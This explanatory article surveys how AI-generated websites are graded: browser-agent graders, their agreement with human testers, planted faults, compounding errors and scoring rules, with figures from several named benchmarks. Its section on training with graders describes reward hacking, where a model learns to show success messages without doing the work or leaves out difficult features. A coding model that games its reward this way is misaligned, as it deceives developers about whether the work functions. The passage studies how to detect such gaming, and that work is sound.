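| Deleting a post breaks the page | The deletion test fails | Later tests in the workflow may fail too |
| A rejected form loses its text | Goes unnoticed unless a test checks for it | The next test may fail |

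Isolated tests can still depend on the same feature, as the first row shows. All ten Zeeter tests register a user first, so a site with broken registration would fail all of them even if everything else worked. Among the failed test cases on apps that started, Tran and colleagues attribute 20.4% to problems with registration, login or user roles.

Vision2Web counts a test case as a failure if an earlier problem prevents the grader from carrying it out. To find out how far the grader got, Pan and colleagues recorded whether it could complete the first action of each test case. Almost all the full-stack sites from their own system started, but the grader couldn't complete the first action in about 24% of the test cases. Another 34% failed later, and 42% passed.

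These figures don't show how many of the 24% were due to earlier faults and how many to a missing button or page. An evaluator could find out by setting up the required state by hand, such as a logged-in account, and rerunning the blocked tests. Reporting blocked tests separately would also help, because a site with one broken login form needs a different repair from a site with ten broken features.

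### Graders that write browser code

Clicking through a site one action at a time is slow, and exact values are hard to read from a screenshot. A grader can instead write a few lines of browser code, run them, look at the result, and decide what to do next. This combines the precision of a script with the flexibility of an agent, since the grader writes the selectors only after seeing the page.

ViBench's evaluator is an agent that tests the site through the browser. Zhong and colleagues describe it as adaptive and based on a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a session that runs code one piece at a time and returns each result. It makes no assumptions about how the site's code is organized.

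On the labeled FlowTide form, where the field has no identifier, such a grader might first list the controls:

```js
await page.locator("input, button")
  .evaluateAll(items => items.map(item => item.outerHTML));
```

The result would include an input named "subscriber" and a "Subscribe" button. The grader could then write:

```js
await page.locator("input[name=subscriber]").fill("abc");
await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Subscribe" }).click();

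const error = page.getByText("Please enter a valid email address");
await error.evaluate(item => getComputedStyle(item).color);
```

The last line returns the color as numbers, such as `rgb(220, 38, 38)`, which the grader can recognize as red. If no message appears, the line fails, and the grader can take a screenshot to find out why. To test Zeeter's character limit, the grader can write `"A".repeat(281)` instead of typing out the characters, which a model may miscount.

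However, code can do things that a visitor can't. Playwright's ordinary click first checks that the button is visible and that nothing covers it. A direct JavaScript click skips these checks, so it could activate a button hidden behind a banner, and the grader would pass a feature that nobody can use. An evaluator should therefore require ordinary clicks and typing for the actions being tested and allow JavaScript only for reading the page.

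### Searching for bugs without test cases

In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same technique without test cases. They argue that AI-generated sites often contain features that a prepared checklist doesn't cover, and that checklists become long and expensive as sites grow. Their agent receives a short document about the site, explores it by writing Playwright code, and returns an overall verdict and a list of bugs. It has up to 250 turns, and after each one it gets the output of its code and a new screenshot.

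The evaluation of this approach used 102 apps that Claude Code built with Claude Opus 4.6. People tested the apps by hand, and several models then searched for bugs the people had missed. People and Claude Code checked each report, and the search continued until it produced no new confirmed bugs.

The main score is the share of an app's known bugs that the agent reports, averaged across apps. If an app has no known bugs, the agent gets full marks for reporting none and zero otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 17 models, with 42.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 41.6 and GPT-5.5 with 39.4, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.6.

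These scores are even weaker than they look. The published percentages imply that 23 of the 102 apps have no known bugs, so a tester that never reported a bug would score about 22.5. Five of the 17 models scored lower than that. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right overall verdict on 83.3% of the apps, but a tester that rejected every app would be right on 77.5%.

Hong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 look for bugs in two other ways, by using a mouse and keyboard and by reading the source code without opening the site. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

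| Method | Main score | Average share of reports that match a known bug | Apps without known bugs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing browser code | 42.6 | 38.3% | 11 of 23 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 32.9 | 27.8% | 9 of 23 |
| Reading the source code | 35.9 | 10.6% | 0 of 23 |

Writing browser code was better than using the mouse and keyboard on all three measures and was cheaper. The comparison with code review is less clear. Code review rejected 101 of the 102 apps, so it scored zero on the apps without known bugs. Assuming the other two methods passed an app only when they had no bugs to report, code review found about 46% of the known bugs in the faulty apps, compared with 41% for browser code. Code review may therefore be a good way to find possible bugs, provided someone then checks each one in the browser.

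Browser agents can do better when they have test cases to follow. In ViBench, the evaluator was given what to check, and it agreed with human experts on 99% of steps. Hong and colleagues' agents, which scored low, had to work out for themselves what might be wrong, on apps chosen to have subtle faults. Some of their reports that matched no known bug may also have been correct, since the list of bugs is probably incomplete.

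Fixed test cases are still better for comparing coding agents because every site gets the same checks. An open search is more useful for finding problems the test cases missed, and an evaluator could then add test cases for confirmed bugs that the requirements cover.

Graders that write code also need a model that programs well. Given a choice of tools, Claude Opus 4.7 mostly wrote code, while the weaker GLM-5V-Turbo mostly used ready-made actions such as single clicks.

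### Date pickers, waiting, uploads and time limits

A working site can fail a test because the browser agent can't operate it. Vals AI found several such problems in the first version of Vibe Code Bench and changed the grader in February 2026.

Choosing dates was one problem. If a booking site uses the browser's own date field, the browser draws the calendar outside the page, where an agent that works from screenshots may not see it. If the site has its own calendar, the agent may need many clicks to reach the right month. Vals AI gave its agent additional tools for elements like these. A grader that writes code can fill in the browser's date field with one command, but that may not work on a custom calendar, because the command can change the visible text without running the code that saves the date.

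If the agent looks at the page too early, the page may still be loading and a feature can seem to be missing. Hong and colleagues take a screenshot only a tenth of a second after the code has run, so they also provide a tool for waiting. An agent that looks too late may miss a confirmation message that appears only briefly. Browser games are particularly difficult because the game continues while the model is choosing its next action. Vals AI improved its agent's ability to wait. Waiting doesn't help with a game that requires quick reactions, but code that presses several keys in quick succession might.

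An agent can't test file uploads without files to upload. Zeeter's first test case, for example, asks the agent to upload a profile image, so Vals AI now supplies sample images, PDFs and data files.

Time limits are harder to set. Besides the limit of 100 actions, Tran and colleagues allow 90 seconds for each response from the grading model and two hours for testing each app. If the agent runs out of time before returning a verdict, the test case fails. This is fair if the site was extremely slow, but the delay may have come from the model's provider. Rerunning these test cases once for every coding agent would show which failures persist.

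Version 1.1.1 has a more general safeguard. A second model reviews every failed check against the screenshots, the state of the page and the agent's actions, and the failure counts only if this evidence supports it. The review should catch cases where the agent clicked the wrong button or gave up too early. But Vals AI describes no such review for passes, so steps that the agent wrongly passes remain uncorrected, and the review can only raise scores. To find these errors, the evaluator would also have to review at least a sample of the passes.

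### What grading costs

Browser agents are expensive because the model has to process a new observation after every action. In the later study by Tran and colleagues, a test case cost $1.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, or about $14 for an app with nine or ten test cases. This is consistent with the $10 to $20 per app that Vals AI paid at launch. GPT-5.2 cost only $0.093 per test case, but it agreed with people on barely a third of the steps, so the saving wasn't worth it.

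Grading an app now costs about $2, which Vals AI says is 85% to 90% less than in version 1.1.1, even though the second model adds some work. The new version uses a newer, faster model for the browser agent and a newer version of Browser Use.

Grading 50 private apps for each of the 53 models on the December 3, 2026 leaderboard would cost about $5,300 at the new price, compared with $26,500 to $53,000 at the launch price. Building an app now often costs more than grading it. For about two thirds of the models with a listed cost, building each app costs more than $2, and for Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first, it costs $22.13. Grading each of Claude Fable 5.2's apps five times would cost less than half as much as building them again.

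## Checking whether the grader is right

A grader can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check. The examples use the FlowTide email field, which must show a specific error message in red when someone enters "abc".

| Mistake | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing a good site | The message appears, but the grader looks too early and reports that it is missing | Have people test the same steps, or grade a site that is known to work |
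| Passing a bad site | The page accepts "abc", but the grader sees some message and doesn't read it | Have people test the same steps, or plant faults in a working site |
| Never reaching the feature | The grader stops scrolling before it gets to the field | Record which controls and which code the grader used |

When a grader never reaches a feature, the results usually don't show why. If a test case covers an email field that the grader never reached, the test is recorded as an ordinary failure. A grader that explores the site freely may leave the field out of its report, so a fault there goes unnoticed.

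### Comparing the grader with people

The most direct check is to have people carry out the same steps as the grader on the same sites. Tran and colleagues did this for six Vibe Code Bench tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each built all six, which gave 18 sites and 1,401 steps. Two people from a group of three tested each site by hand. They had the same instructions and had practiced on an example, but they couldn't see the code, the model's name, or each other's verdicts.

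Four models also graded every site once. The table shows how often each of them agreed with the human reviewers.

| Grader | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | All reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% |

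Pairs of reviewers agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of the steps. Three of the graders are therefore only about five to seven percentage points below what a second person would achieve.

GPT-5.2 agreed with people less often than a coin toss would, which is about half the time. It probably favored one verdict strongly on steps where people mostly gave the other, but you can't tell from the agreement rate which verdict it favored. A study should therefore report both the share of good steps that the grader fails and the share of broken steps that it passes. GPT-5.2 was also among the best builders in the same paper, so a model that builds good sites isn't necessarily good at testing them.

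Three of the four graders had built some of the sites they graded. The table pools all 18 sites, so it can't show whether any of these graders favored its own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became the benchmark's grader, had built none of the sites.

Human testers also make mistakes. Krishnan reports that the browser agent was sometimes more persistent than human testers and found features they had missed. Nobody resolved the disagreements in the 18-site study, so some of the grader's apparent errors are probably human errors. A third person could review each disputed step using the grader's screenshots, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have meant reviewing fewer than 400 steps.

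The results of such a study apply only to the grader it tested. Vals AI has since replaced the browser agent's model and gives no agreement figure for the new one.

### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

Zhong and colleagues report that ViBench's evaluator agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps. The evaluator may well be better than one that scored 86%, but the ViBench steps may also have been clearer, or the experts may have reached their verdicts differently, for example by settling disagreements first. In the Vibe Code Bench study, no grader could have agreed with every reviewer 99% of the time, because the reviewers didn't agree with one another that often.

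The share of steps that work also affects the figure. Suppose a grader passes 98% of good steps and fails 80% of broken ones:

- If 95% of the steps work, it gives the right verdict on 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1% of them.
- If 60% of the steps work, it gives the right verdict on 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 80% = 90.8%.

The grader is equally good in both cases. In the first sample, even a grader that passed everything would be right 95% of the time. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes the same problem in models that judge other models' outputs. Bad outputs are usually rare, so a judge that approves nearly everything can seem accurate.

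One remedy is to measure the two error rates on a human-labeled sample and correct the overall result. If the grader passes a share *a* of good steps and a share *b* of broken ones, and a share *g* of all steps really works, it will pass

*p* = *a* × *g* + *b* × (1 − *g*), so *g* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

For the grader above, *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.20. If it passes 82% of the steps, about 79.5% of all the steps really work. AICET used a more elaborate correction based on the same two rates. With five human-labeled datasets, its largest error fell to 1.2%, about half that of the best group of 14 judging models.

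The correction makes an average more accurate but can't identify which verdicts are wrong. It also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same on new sites. If a new coding agent often builds unusual menus that the grader misjudges, the old rates will no longer be accurate.

### Grading the same site again

Repeated grading needs no human testers and shows how much of a score is chance. Tran and colleagues used it to compare two sources of variation, again with six tasks and three models. First, each model built every app five times, and the grader tested each build once. Then they kept one build of each app and had the grader test it five times. The table gives the average scores and their standard errors, which show roughly how far each average might be off by chance.

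| Coding model | Five builds, each graded once | One build, graded five times | Published share of variance from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 | 73.5% |

The published shares come from squaring the standard errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, building's share is 25 / (25 + 9) = 73.5%. But the grader also tested each of the five builds, so the 25 already includes some variation from grading. Subtracting that variation gives (25 − 9) / 25 = 64% from building and 36% from grading. For the other two models, building still accounts for more than 91%. All of these shares are rough because there were so few repetitions.

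The Gemini 3.1 Pro row shows how repeated grading can mislead. The model's selected builds scored close to 38% each time they were graded, but five new builds averaged only 19%. Grading the selected builds more often would have made the 38% figure more precise, but it would still have been about twice the model's average. If most of the variation comes from building, an evaluator learns more from additional builds than from regrading.

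Repetition also can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time. If the grader can't operate a certain calendar, it will fail a working booking form in all five runs, and the results will look consistent.

### Planting faults in working sites

An evaluator can also plant faults in working sites and see whether the grader notices, much as Evil Martians recommends for scripts.

In *WebGrader*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026) applied this method to 100 working applications, including shops, dashboards and travel sites. They made eight copies of each application, each with a single fault. They then ran the good and faulty versions side by side to confirm that the fault changed the site's behavior and that a tester could still reach the affected feature. Of the 800 copies, 778 met both conditions. In one of them, the page shows a success message when a visitor adds a record, but the table still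 has the same four rows, so a grader that reads only the message would pass the faulty site.

Chen and colleagues developed their grader, also called WebGrader, on 80 of the applications. They tested it on the other 20 and on 160 faulty copies of them.

| Grader | Faulty sites detected | Working sites accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 20% | 90% |
| Browser agent | 60% | 80% |
| First version of WebGrader | 65% | 80% |
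| Final version of WebGrader | 85% | 95% |

The final version still missed 24 of the 160 faults. It detected 93% of those that a single action exposes, but only 79% of those that take four or more actions to reach.

The 95% for working sites is uncertain because it comes from only 20 sites, of which WebGrader accepted 19. The true rate of wrongful rejections could be close to zero or above 20%. WebGrader's fault reports were correct 99.3% of the time, but this figure is high partly because the test had eight faulty sites for every working one. If 90 of 100 sites worked, the same error rates would produce about 8.5 correct fault reports and 4.5 false ones, so only 65% of the reports would be correct.

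The final version caught 39 faults that the first had missed, but it also missed 7 that the first had caught. Evaluators should therefore rerun the whole set after changing a grader, not only the cases the change was meant to fix.

### How small errors add up

A long test needs a much more accurate grader than a short one. Suppose a site is flawless and the grader wrongly fails each working step with probability *e*. The site gets through *n* steps without a wrong failure with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, the results are:

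| Steps | Chance that a flawless site passes all of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 320 | 4.0% |

A typical test case in Vibe Code Bench has ten steps, and the test cases for one of its apps have about 100 steps in total. For a flawless site to have a 90% chance of passing 320 steps, the grader could wrongly fail only about one step in 3,000.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, that the grader checks each step once, that a site must pass every step, and that errors are independent. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because a grader that can't use a calendar may fail every step that needs a date on one site and make no mistakes on a site without dates. If all the errors fell on 1% of flawless sites, the other 99% would pass every step. Real graders probably pass between 4% and 99% of flawless sites. An evaluator can measure the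 actual share by grading sites that people have confirmed to be flawless and counting how many pass every step.

A grader is most likely to wrongly pass a site that is almost right. If it misses 15% of faults, a site with one fault passes 15% of the time, but a site with three independent faults passes only 0.3% of the time. A strict score can therefore underrate flawless sites and overrate sites with one remaining fault, which makes the best coding agents especially hard to compare.

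### Vals AI's second judge

Vibe Code Bench used to pass a test case if at least 90% of its steps passed, which allowed for some grading errors, but it now requires every step to pass. Krishnan explains that Vals AI chose the 90% threshold based on how often human testers agreed. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of steps, a working feature would pass a ten-step test 99.6% of the time under the old rule, but only 90.4% of the time under the new one.

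As described in the previous section, Vals AI introduced the stricter rule together with a second model that reviews failures. If this second model removed four fifths of the wrong failures, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.2%. A flawless site would then pass ten steps 98% of the time and 320 steps 53% of the time. The actual reduction is unknown, but even an imperfect review could make a large difference.

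The second judge can also overturn correct failure verdicts. Suppose the browser agent wrongly passes 10% of broken steps, and the second judge overturns 5% of the agent's correct failure verdicts. Then 14.5% of broken steps would pass, because the second judge doesn't review the original 10% and adds another 4.5% (5% of the remaining 90%).

Its evidence is limited to what the browser agent recorded. If the agent gave up before finding a button, the screenshots may not show whether the button exists. An uncertain failure like this wouldn't count, which favors the coding agent.

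When Vals AI regraded its old builds, it changed the browser agent, the faulty test steps and the passing rule all at once. The stricter rule lowered scores, which obscures how much the second judge raised them. Grading the same builds with and without the second judge would show its effect.

If people reviewed a random sample of 300 passed steps and found no mistakes, the share of wrong passes would probably be below 1%. AICET proposes having several models judge each output and treating it as suspect if even a few reject it. This catches more wrong passes but also produces more false alarms. If three independent judges each wrongly reject 1% of good steps, then flagging every step that at least one judge rejects would flag about 3% of the good steps. A flagged step should therefore get another look before it counts as a failure.

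### Features the grader never reached

To make it less likely that WebCraftBench's exploring agent overlooks a feature, Liu and colleagues guide it with code coverage, a measure of how much of a program has run during testing:

1. A tool adds a counter to every JavaScript statement in the submitted site.
2. The agent explores the site like a software tester, without seeing the code.
3. If three actions in a row run no new code, a second model reads the code that hasn't run yet and suggests what to try next.
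4. The exploration ends when the agent considers it complete or has taken 100 steps, and the judging models then score what it recorded.

On the FlowTide page, the second model might detect that the code for rejecting an address has never run and suggest entering an invalid address.

Liu and colleagues compared exploration with and without these suggestions on 360 sites built by Claude Opus 5. The median share of JavaScript functions that ran rose from 91.9% to 94.3%, and the number of sites below 90% fell from 139 to 99. The number below 70% hardly changed, going from 17 to 15. When people inspected such sites, they mostly found faults that blocked access to the rest of the site, such as an entry page that crashed immediately. A visitor would have been blocked too, so a low score is fair.

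High coverage doesn't guarantee a thorough check. A feature that the coding agent never built has no code, so a site can reach 100% coverage with half the requirements missing. Code can also run without anyone noticing that its result is wrong. Because this experiment measured only coverage, it doesn't show whether the suggestions made the scores more accurate.

Liu and colleagues tested the whole method on 197 pairs of sites for which people had chosen the better one. WebCraftBench chose the same site in 168 pairs (85.3%). It agreed with people on 73.8% of the pairs with the closest scores and on 49 of the 50 pairs with the widest score gaps. In the one exception among those 50, the human rater preferred a polished game that crashed after the entry page to a plain Sudoku game that worked. The 85.3% is close to the step agreement in the Vibe Code Bench study, but it measures agreement about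 which of two sites is better, not about whether a site meets a requirement.

The choice of judge affected the scores much more than the ranking. When Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced Claude Opus 4.8, 130 of the 136 pairs of coding models kept their order, but the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7. Both judges used the same recorded explorations, so this comparison can't reveal features that the exploring agent missed.

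WebGrader's grading also depends heavily on reaching the right place. The first version carried out the action it was supposed to judge in only 78.1% of its planned checks, compared with 91.7% for the final version.

### When the grader trains the model

Developers can also use a grader to train coding models through reinforcement learning. The model builds several sites for the same request, the grader's scores serve as rewards, and training makes the model more likely to produce sites like those that scored highest. If the grader accepts a success message without checking whether the site saved the record, the model may learn to build sites that show the message without saving the record, which researchers call reward hacking.

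Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They considered a browser agent too slow and expensive for training, so nothing in their reward involves using the site. A project that breaks the format rules or doesn't build gets zero. Otherwise, the reward has these parts:

- up to 5 points from GPT-4o, which looks at screenshots and rates the design and any visible signs of function
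- 0.1 points if the site runs without logged errors
- 0.1 points if the model puts its reasoning inside the required tags

The model first learned from 600 example sites and then went through reinforcement learning.

| *WebGen-Bench* result | Original model | After the examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional success | 1.6% | 20.1% | 29.2% |
| Sites that render | 30.6% | 30.7% | 95.9% |

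Most of the functional gain came from the examples. Reinforcement learning tripled the share of sites that render but raised functional success by less than half. This fits a reward that is zero when a site won't build and is computed without testing any buttons.

To check the reward, Jiang and colleagues had three experienced developers rate 101 sites for function and appearance. The correlation between the developers' ratings and the reward was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. But a reward that tracked only appearance could also correlate well with a rating that combines function and appearance.

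They also tried different weights for the two small bonuses, partly to prevent reward hacking. A larger bonus for error-free logs tended to lower functional success when the bonus for tagged reasoning was small. This may be because a page that does almost nothing also produces no errors.

The trained model received the highest appearance score of any model tested, 3.94 out of 5. GPT-4o provided both the training reward and this score, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. GPT-4o also operated the browser in the functional tests. A different judge would be needed to tell how much of the high score reflects better design.

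Chen and colleagues base 70% of their reward on function, as judged by WebGrader, and 30% on appearance. WebGrader lists the required interactions before it inspects the site, so the list still includes features the site is missing. It then writes Playwright code for the site, runs it, and compares the page before and after each action. A feature passes only if the action took place and the evidence shows the requested result. Chen and colleagues stopped changing the grader once training began.

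They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same requests with different rewards. The model reached 44.1% functional success on *WebGen-Bench* when trained with the first version of WebGrader and 52.0% with the final version, while its appearance score hardly changed. On 250 other tasks with scripted tests, the share of passed test cases rose from 33.5% to 39.9%. The training did not use these scripts, and a trick that fools WebGrader would be unlikely to work on them. This is good evidence that the model really improved, although each reward had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

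Chen and colleagues also examined the 12,124 verdicts from training to see whether the model could gain reward by leaving out difficult features. Of these verdicts, 2,159 were inconclusive at first, and in 1,784 of those cases the site lacked the control or behavior being tested. If the reward had ignored these cases, a site with two working features, one broken one and one missing one would have scored 2 out of 3 instead of 2 out of 4. WebGrader therefore counted missing features as failures. It left out only the remaining 375 verdicts, where the uncertainty came from the grader itself. Counting those as failures too would have changed which sites scored highest in only 3% of the groups.

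This check doesn't cover the 5,930 passes, and WebGrader missed 15% of the planted faults. Those faults also resemble ordinary programming mistakes, while a model in training may learn a trick nobody thought to plant. To look for such tricks, people could regularly test some of the highest-scoring sites during training. Whenever they find a fault the grader passed, they can add it to the planted faults for the next version of the grader.

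## Turning test results into a score

A grader may return hundreds of verdicts on a single site, and the evaluator has to combine them into a score. The same verdicts can produce very different scores depending on the rule used to combine them.

### One site under four rules

Suppose a site has ten test cases of ten steps each. Five test cases pass completely, and one step fails in each of the other five.

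| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that pass | 95% | How much of what the grader checked works? |
| Share of test cases with at least 90% of their steps passed | 100% | How many features work, apart from small faults? |
| Share of test cases with every step passed | 50% | How many features work completely? |
| Full pass | No | Can the customer use the site without repairs? |

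If all five failed steps were in the same test case, the share of steps passed would still be 95%, but both rules for test cases would give a score of 90%. The 90% rule therefore gives a higher score to the site with five small faults, while the strict rule gives a higher score to the site with one badly broken feature.

Vibe Code Bench originally used the 90% rule to tolerate minor errors. It scored test cases rather than steps so that successful steps in unrelated tests couldn't offset a broken core step. Many easy steps, such as registering a user, also recur in several tests, which raises the share of steps that pass.

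The 90% rule can't separate minor errors from serious ones, though, because it only counts steps. A social network that fails only the step where a new post should appear still passes a ten-step test, even though nobody can post. The result also depends on how the test's author divides the test into steps. A nine-step test allows no failures, since eight out of nine is only 89%, but adding a trivial step, such as opening the home page, allows one.

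Evaluators can give important features more weight and calculate the score by dividing the weight of the features that pass by the total weight. Chen and colleagues do this in the reward they use for training. In their set of planted faults, most required interactions have a weight of 2 and a few have a weight of 3. If nine features have a weight of 2 and one has a weight of 3, failing the important feature lowers the score by 3/21, or about 14 percentage points, compared with 10 if all the weights were equal. If the site is useless without that feature, making it a mandatory criterion is better than giving it a slightly higher weight.

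### Half credit for partial results

In *WebGen-Bench*, the grader can also return "partial", which earns half credit. Chen and colleagues give the formula for its 647 test cases as

functional success = (*yes* + 0.5 × *partial*) / 647.

One of the models trained in the paper got 216 yes, 139 partial and 292 no verdicts. Each partial verdict counts as half a yes, so the model's score is (216 + 69.5) / 647 = 44.1%. Without credit for partial verdicts it would be 33.4%, and with full credit 54.9%.

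Giving partial verdicts half credit is a convention. A site on which every feature half works scores 50%, and so does a site on which half the features work and the rest do nothing, though visitors would probably judge the two very differently. Chen and colleagues publish the counts for all three verdicts, so readers can apply their own rule. Their best model got 256 yes and 161 partial verdicts. It leads the other model by 7.9 percentage points with half credit and by 6.2 points if partial verdicts earn nothing.

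Partial credit can raise scores considerably when agents get close to the goal without reaching it. In *SWE-Recreation*, Xu and Yu (2026) had agents explore 54 existing websites and Android apps on screen and then rebuild them. The highest score among the five systems tested was 0.530 on a weighted measure of how faithful the copies were, but no system fully reproduced more than 22.9% of the requirements.

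### Averaging by site or pooling all tests

When a benchmark covers several sites, the evaluator can average the sites' scores, as Vibe Code Bench does, or pool all the test cases and calculate one score from them, as WebGen-Bench does.

Averaging scores by site and pooling all tests can give different results when some sites have more tests than others. Apps in Vibe Code Bench have between 6 and 23 test cases. If an agent passes all 6 on one app and none of the 23 on another, it scores 50% when averaged by site but 21% when pooled (6 of 29). Qiao and colleagues' JoyFrontBench has between 11 and 52 criteria per site, so pooling would give the site with the most criteria almost five times the weight of the site with the fewest.

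Averaging by site estimates how well the agent will do on a typical project, which is what most customers want to know. Pooling gives more weight to sites with more tests, which can be reasonable if those sites involve more work. But a site may have many tests because its test writer was thorough.

Chen and colleagues' model improved by 7.9 points when they pool the test cases and by 5.7 points when every site counts equally, so it must have improved more on sites with many test cases. On their other benchmark, the same model passed 39.9% of the test cases in the main results, but 80.1% when they averaged the pass rates of individual tasks. Weighting alone could explain the gap only if the model did far worse on tasks with many tests, so the two figures may also have different denominators.

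The evaluator also has to decide how to score repeated attempts. The startup AfterQuery tested app-building tools on six apps, pooled the points and counted only the best of three attempts. In its example, a tool scores 25, 0 (a failed deployment) and 30 out of 40. The tool gets 30 points, or 75%, although its average is 46%. The higher figure is relevant to a customer who is willing to order three versions and test them all, but the average is more relevant to someone who orders one site.

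### From test cases to whole products

A site can pass nearly all its test cases and still not be ready to use. If each of *n* test cases passes with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the whole site passes with probability *p*^*n*. Products in ViBench 2.0 have 32 test plans on average, which gives these results:

| Test plans passed | Products that fully work |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
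| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.7% | 91% |

An agent that improves from passing 90% of test plans to passing 98% would therefore go from building almost no working products to building them about half the time. Catasta reports a similar rise over three releases of one model family, from 3% to 53% working builds on the public products. The share of working features may have grown much less.

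The three strongest models in ViBench 2.0 pass up to 98% of test plans but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The 65% is higher than the 52% in the table, probably because failures cluster in certain products.

When each product has 32 test plans, a model that passes 98% of all plans could have produced anywhere from 36% to 98% fully working products. It fails 0.64 plans per product on average, so if no product fails more than one plan, 64% of products have a fault. If the failures are instead concentrated in products that fail every plan, only 2% of products have a fault.

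Failures cluster partly because a single fault, such as a broken login, can make many tests fail. Some products are also harder than others. A model that passed every test plan on half of the products and 96% on the other half would pass 98% overall, but about 64% of its products would fully work. Differences in the number of test plans have a similar but smaller effect. If half the products had 16 plans and the rest had 48, 55% would fully work if failures were independent, compared with 52% if every product had 32.

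The comparison between 52% and 65% is rough for several reasons. The two maxima may belong to different models. If the model with 65% working products passed only 97% of its test plans, we would expect 38% of its products to work if failures were independent, so its failures would have to be more clustered than the comparison suggests. Rounding also matters, since a pass rate of 98.4% would raise the prediction from 52% to 60%. There are also only 17 products, so if each model built every product once, 65% would be 11 products and 52% about 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

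The original Vibe Code Bench results are stronger evidence of clustering. The five best models averaged 56%, but 8.8% of their apps passed every test case and 12.8% failed every one. If failures were independent, only 3% of apps would have passed every test case and less than 1% would have failed every one, even if each app had only six test cases, the minimum.

Other benchmarks also show large gaps between partial and complete success. PACE-Bench, the benchmark in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, has 43 tasks in which agents extend a company's existing software, with about 17 checks per task. The best of 11 configurations completed six tasks (14.0%).

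Google's *Android Bench 2.0*, which covers phone apps, reports both the average share of the work completed and the share of runs passed. Claude Opus 5.5 completes 84.7% of the work on average but passes 32.7% of its runs. On one task, converting a habit tracker to a native Android app, it averages 95% but passes none of its five runs. Kimi K3 and GPT 6 Luna have similar pass rates, 12.0% and 10.7%, but Kimi K3 completes 72.8% of the work and GPT 6 Luna 53.2%. A developer who plans to finish the app by hand would care about that difference, but a customer who needs a finished app might not.

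### The regrading of Vibe Code Bench

When a model's score changes between two versions of a benchmark, it is often unclear whether the model built better sites or the grading changed. In November 2026, Vals AI regraded the same Vibe Code Bench apps, so any change in the scores had to come from the grading.

Scores fell across the board. Vals AI attributes this to the stricter rule for passing a test case. Applied to the same verdicts, the stricter rule can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. But Vals AI made three other changes at the same time:

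| Change | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Every step must pass | Lower |
| A second model reviews failed checks | Higher |
| Vals AI corrected or removed faulty test steps | Mostly higher |
| A newer model operates the browser | Either direction |

The fall in scores is the combined effect of all four changes. Suppose a model's score went from 80% to 72%. The stricter rule might have lowered it by 15 points while the other changes raised it by 7. Or the rule could have lowered it by only 5 points, and the new browser agent by another 3 by detecting faults the old one missed. Vals AI's release notes don't include the old scores, so readers can't even tell how far each model's score fell.

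Vals AI could measure the effect of the rule without running the grader again. The grader returns a verdict on every step, so Vals AI could apply both rules to the same verdicts and compare the scores. It could measure the effect of the new grader by applying the old rule to the old and new verdicts, using only test cases whose wording hadn't changed.

The stricter rule may also have changed the ranking, because it takes many points from a model whose apps have many features with one small fault each and almost none from a model whose features either work or fail completely. A chart of Vibe Code Bench scores over time needs a separate line starting on November 23, 2026, because otherwise the change in grading will look like a decline in the models.

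### Usable and excellent games

An evaluator can also grade a site as a whole. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebGameBench*, had coding agents build 111 browser games from written specifications, and a browser agent gave each game one of three labels:

- **Excellent:** the game meets the main requirements completely and reliably.
- **Usable:** people can play the game, but it has faults outside its core.
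- **Unusable:** the game doesn't open, or players can't get through its core loop.

The usable rate counts both excellent games and games that are playable with faults. The best configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.7, produced 104 games with a valid label, of which 21 were excellent, 59 were playable with faults, and 24 were unusable. Its usable rate was therefore 76.9%, but its excellent rate was only 20.2%.

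The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a usable rate of 62.2% with its reasoning mode on and 44.1% with it off, but its excellent rate was 12.6% with reasoning and 16.2% without. The difference in excellent rates is only four games and could be chance, but the large lead in usable games clearly doesn't extend to excellent ones.

The excellent rate is also less reliable than the usable rate. You et al. had people play 43 of the games. At the grader's highest reasoning setting, its labels matched theirs 85.0% of the time on whether a game was usable, but only 50.0% of the time on the exact label. It rated 12 games that people considered excellent as only usable. The true excellent rate may therefore be well above 20.2%, and part of the gap between the two rates may come from strict grading.

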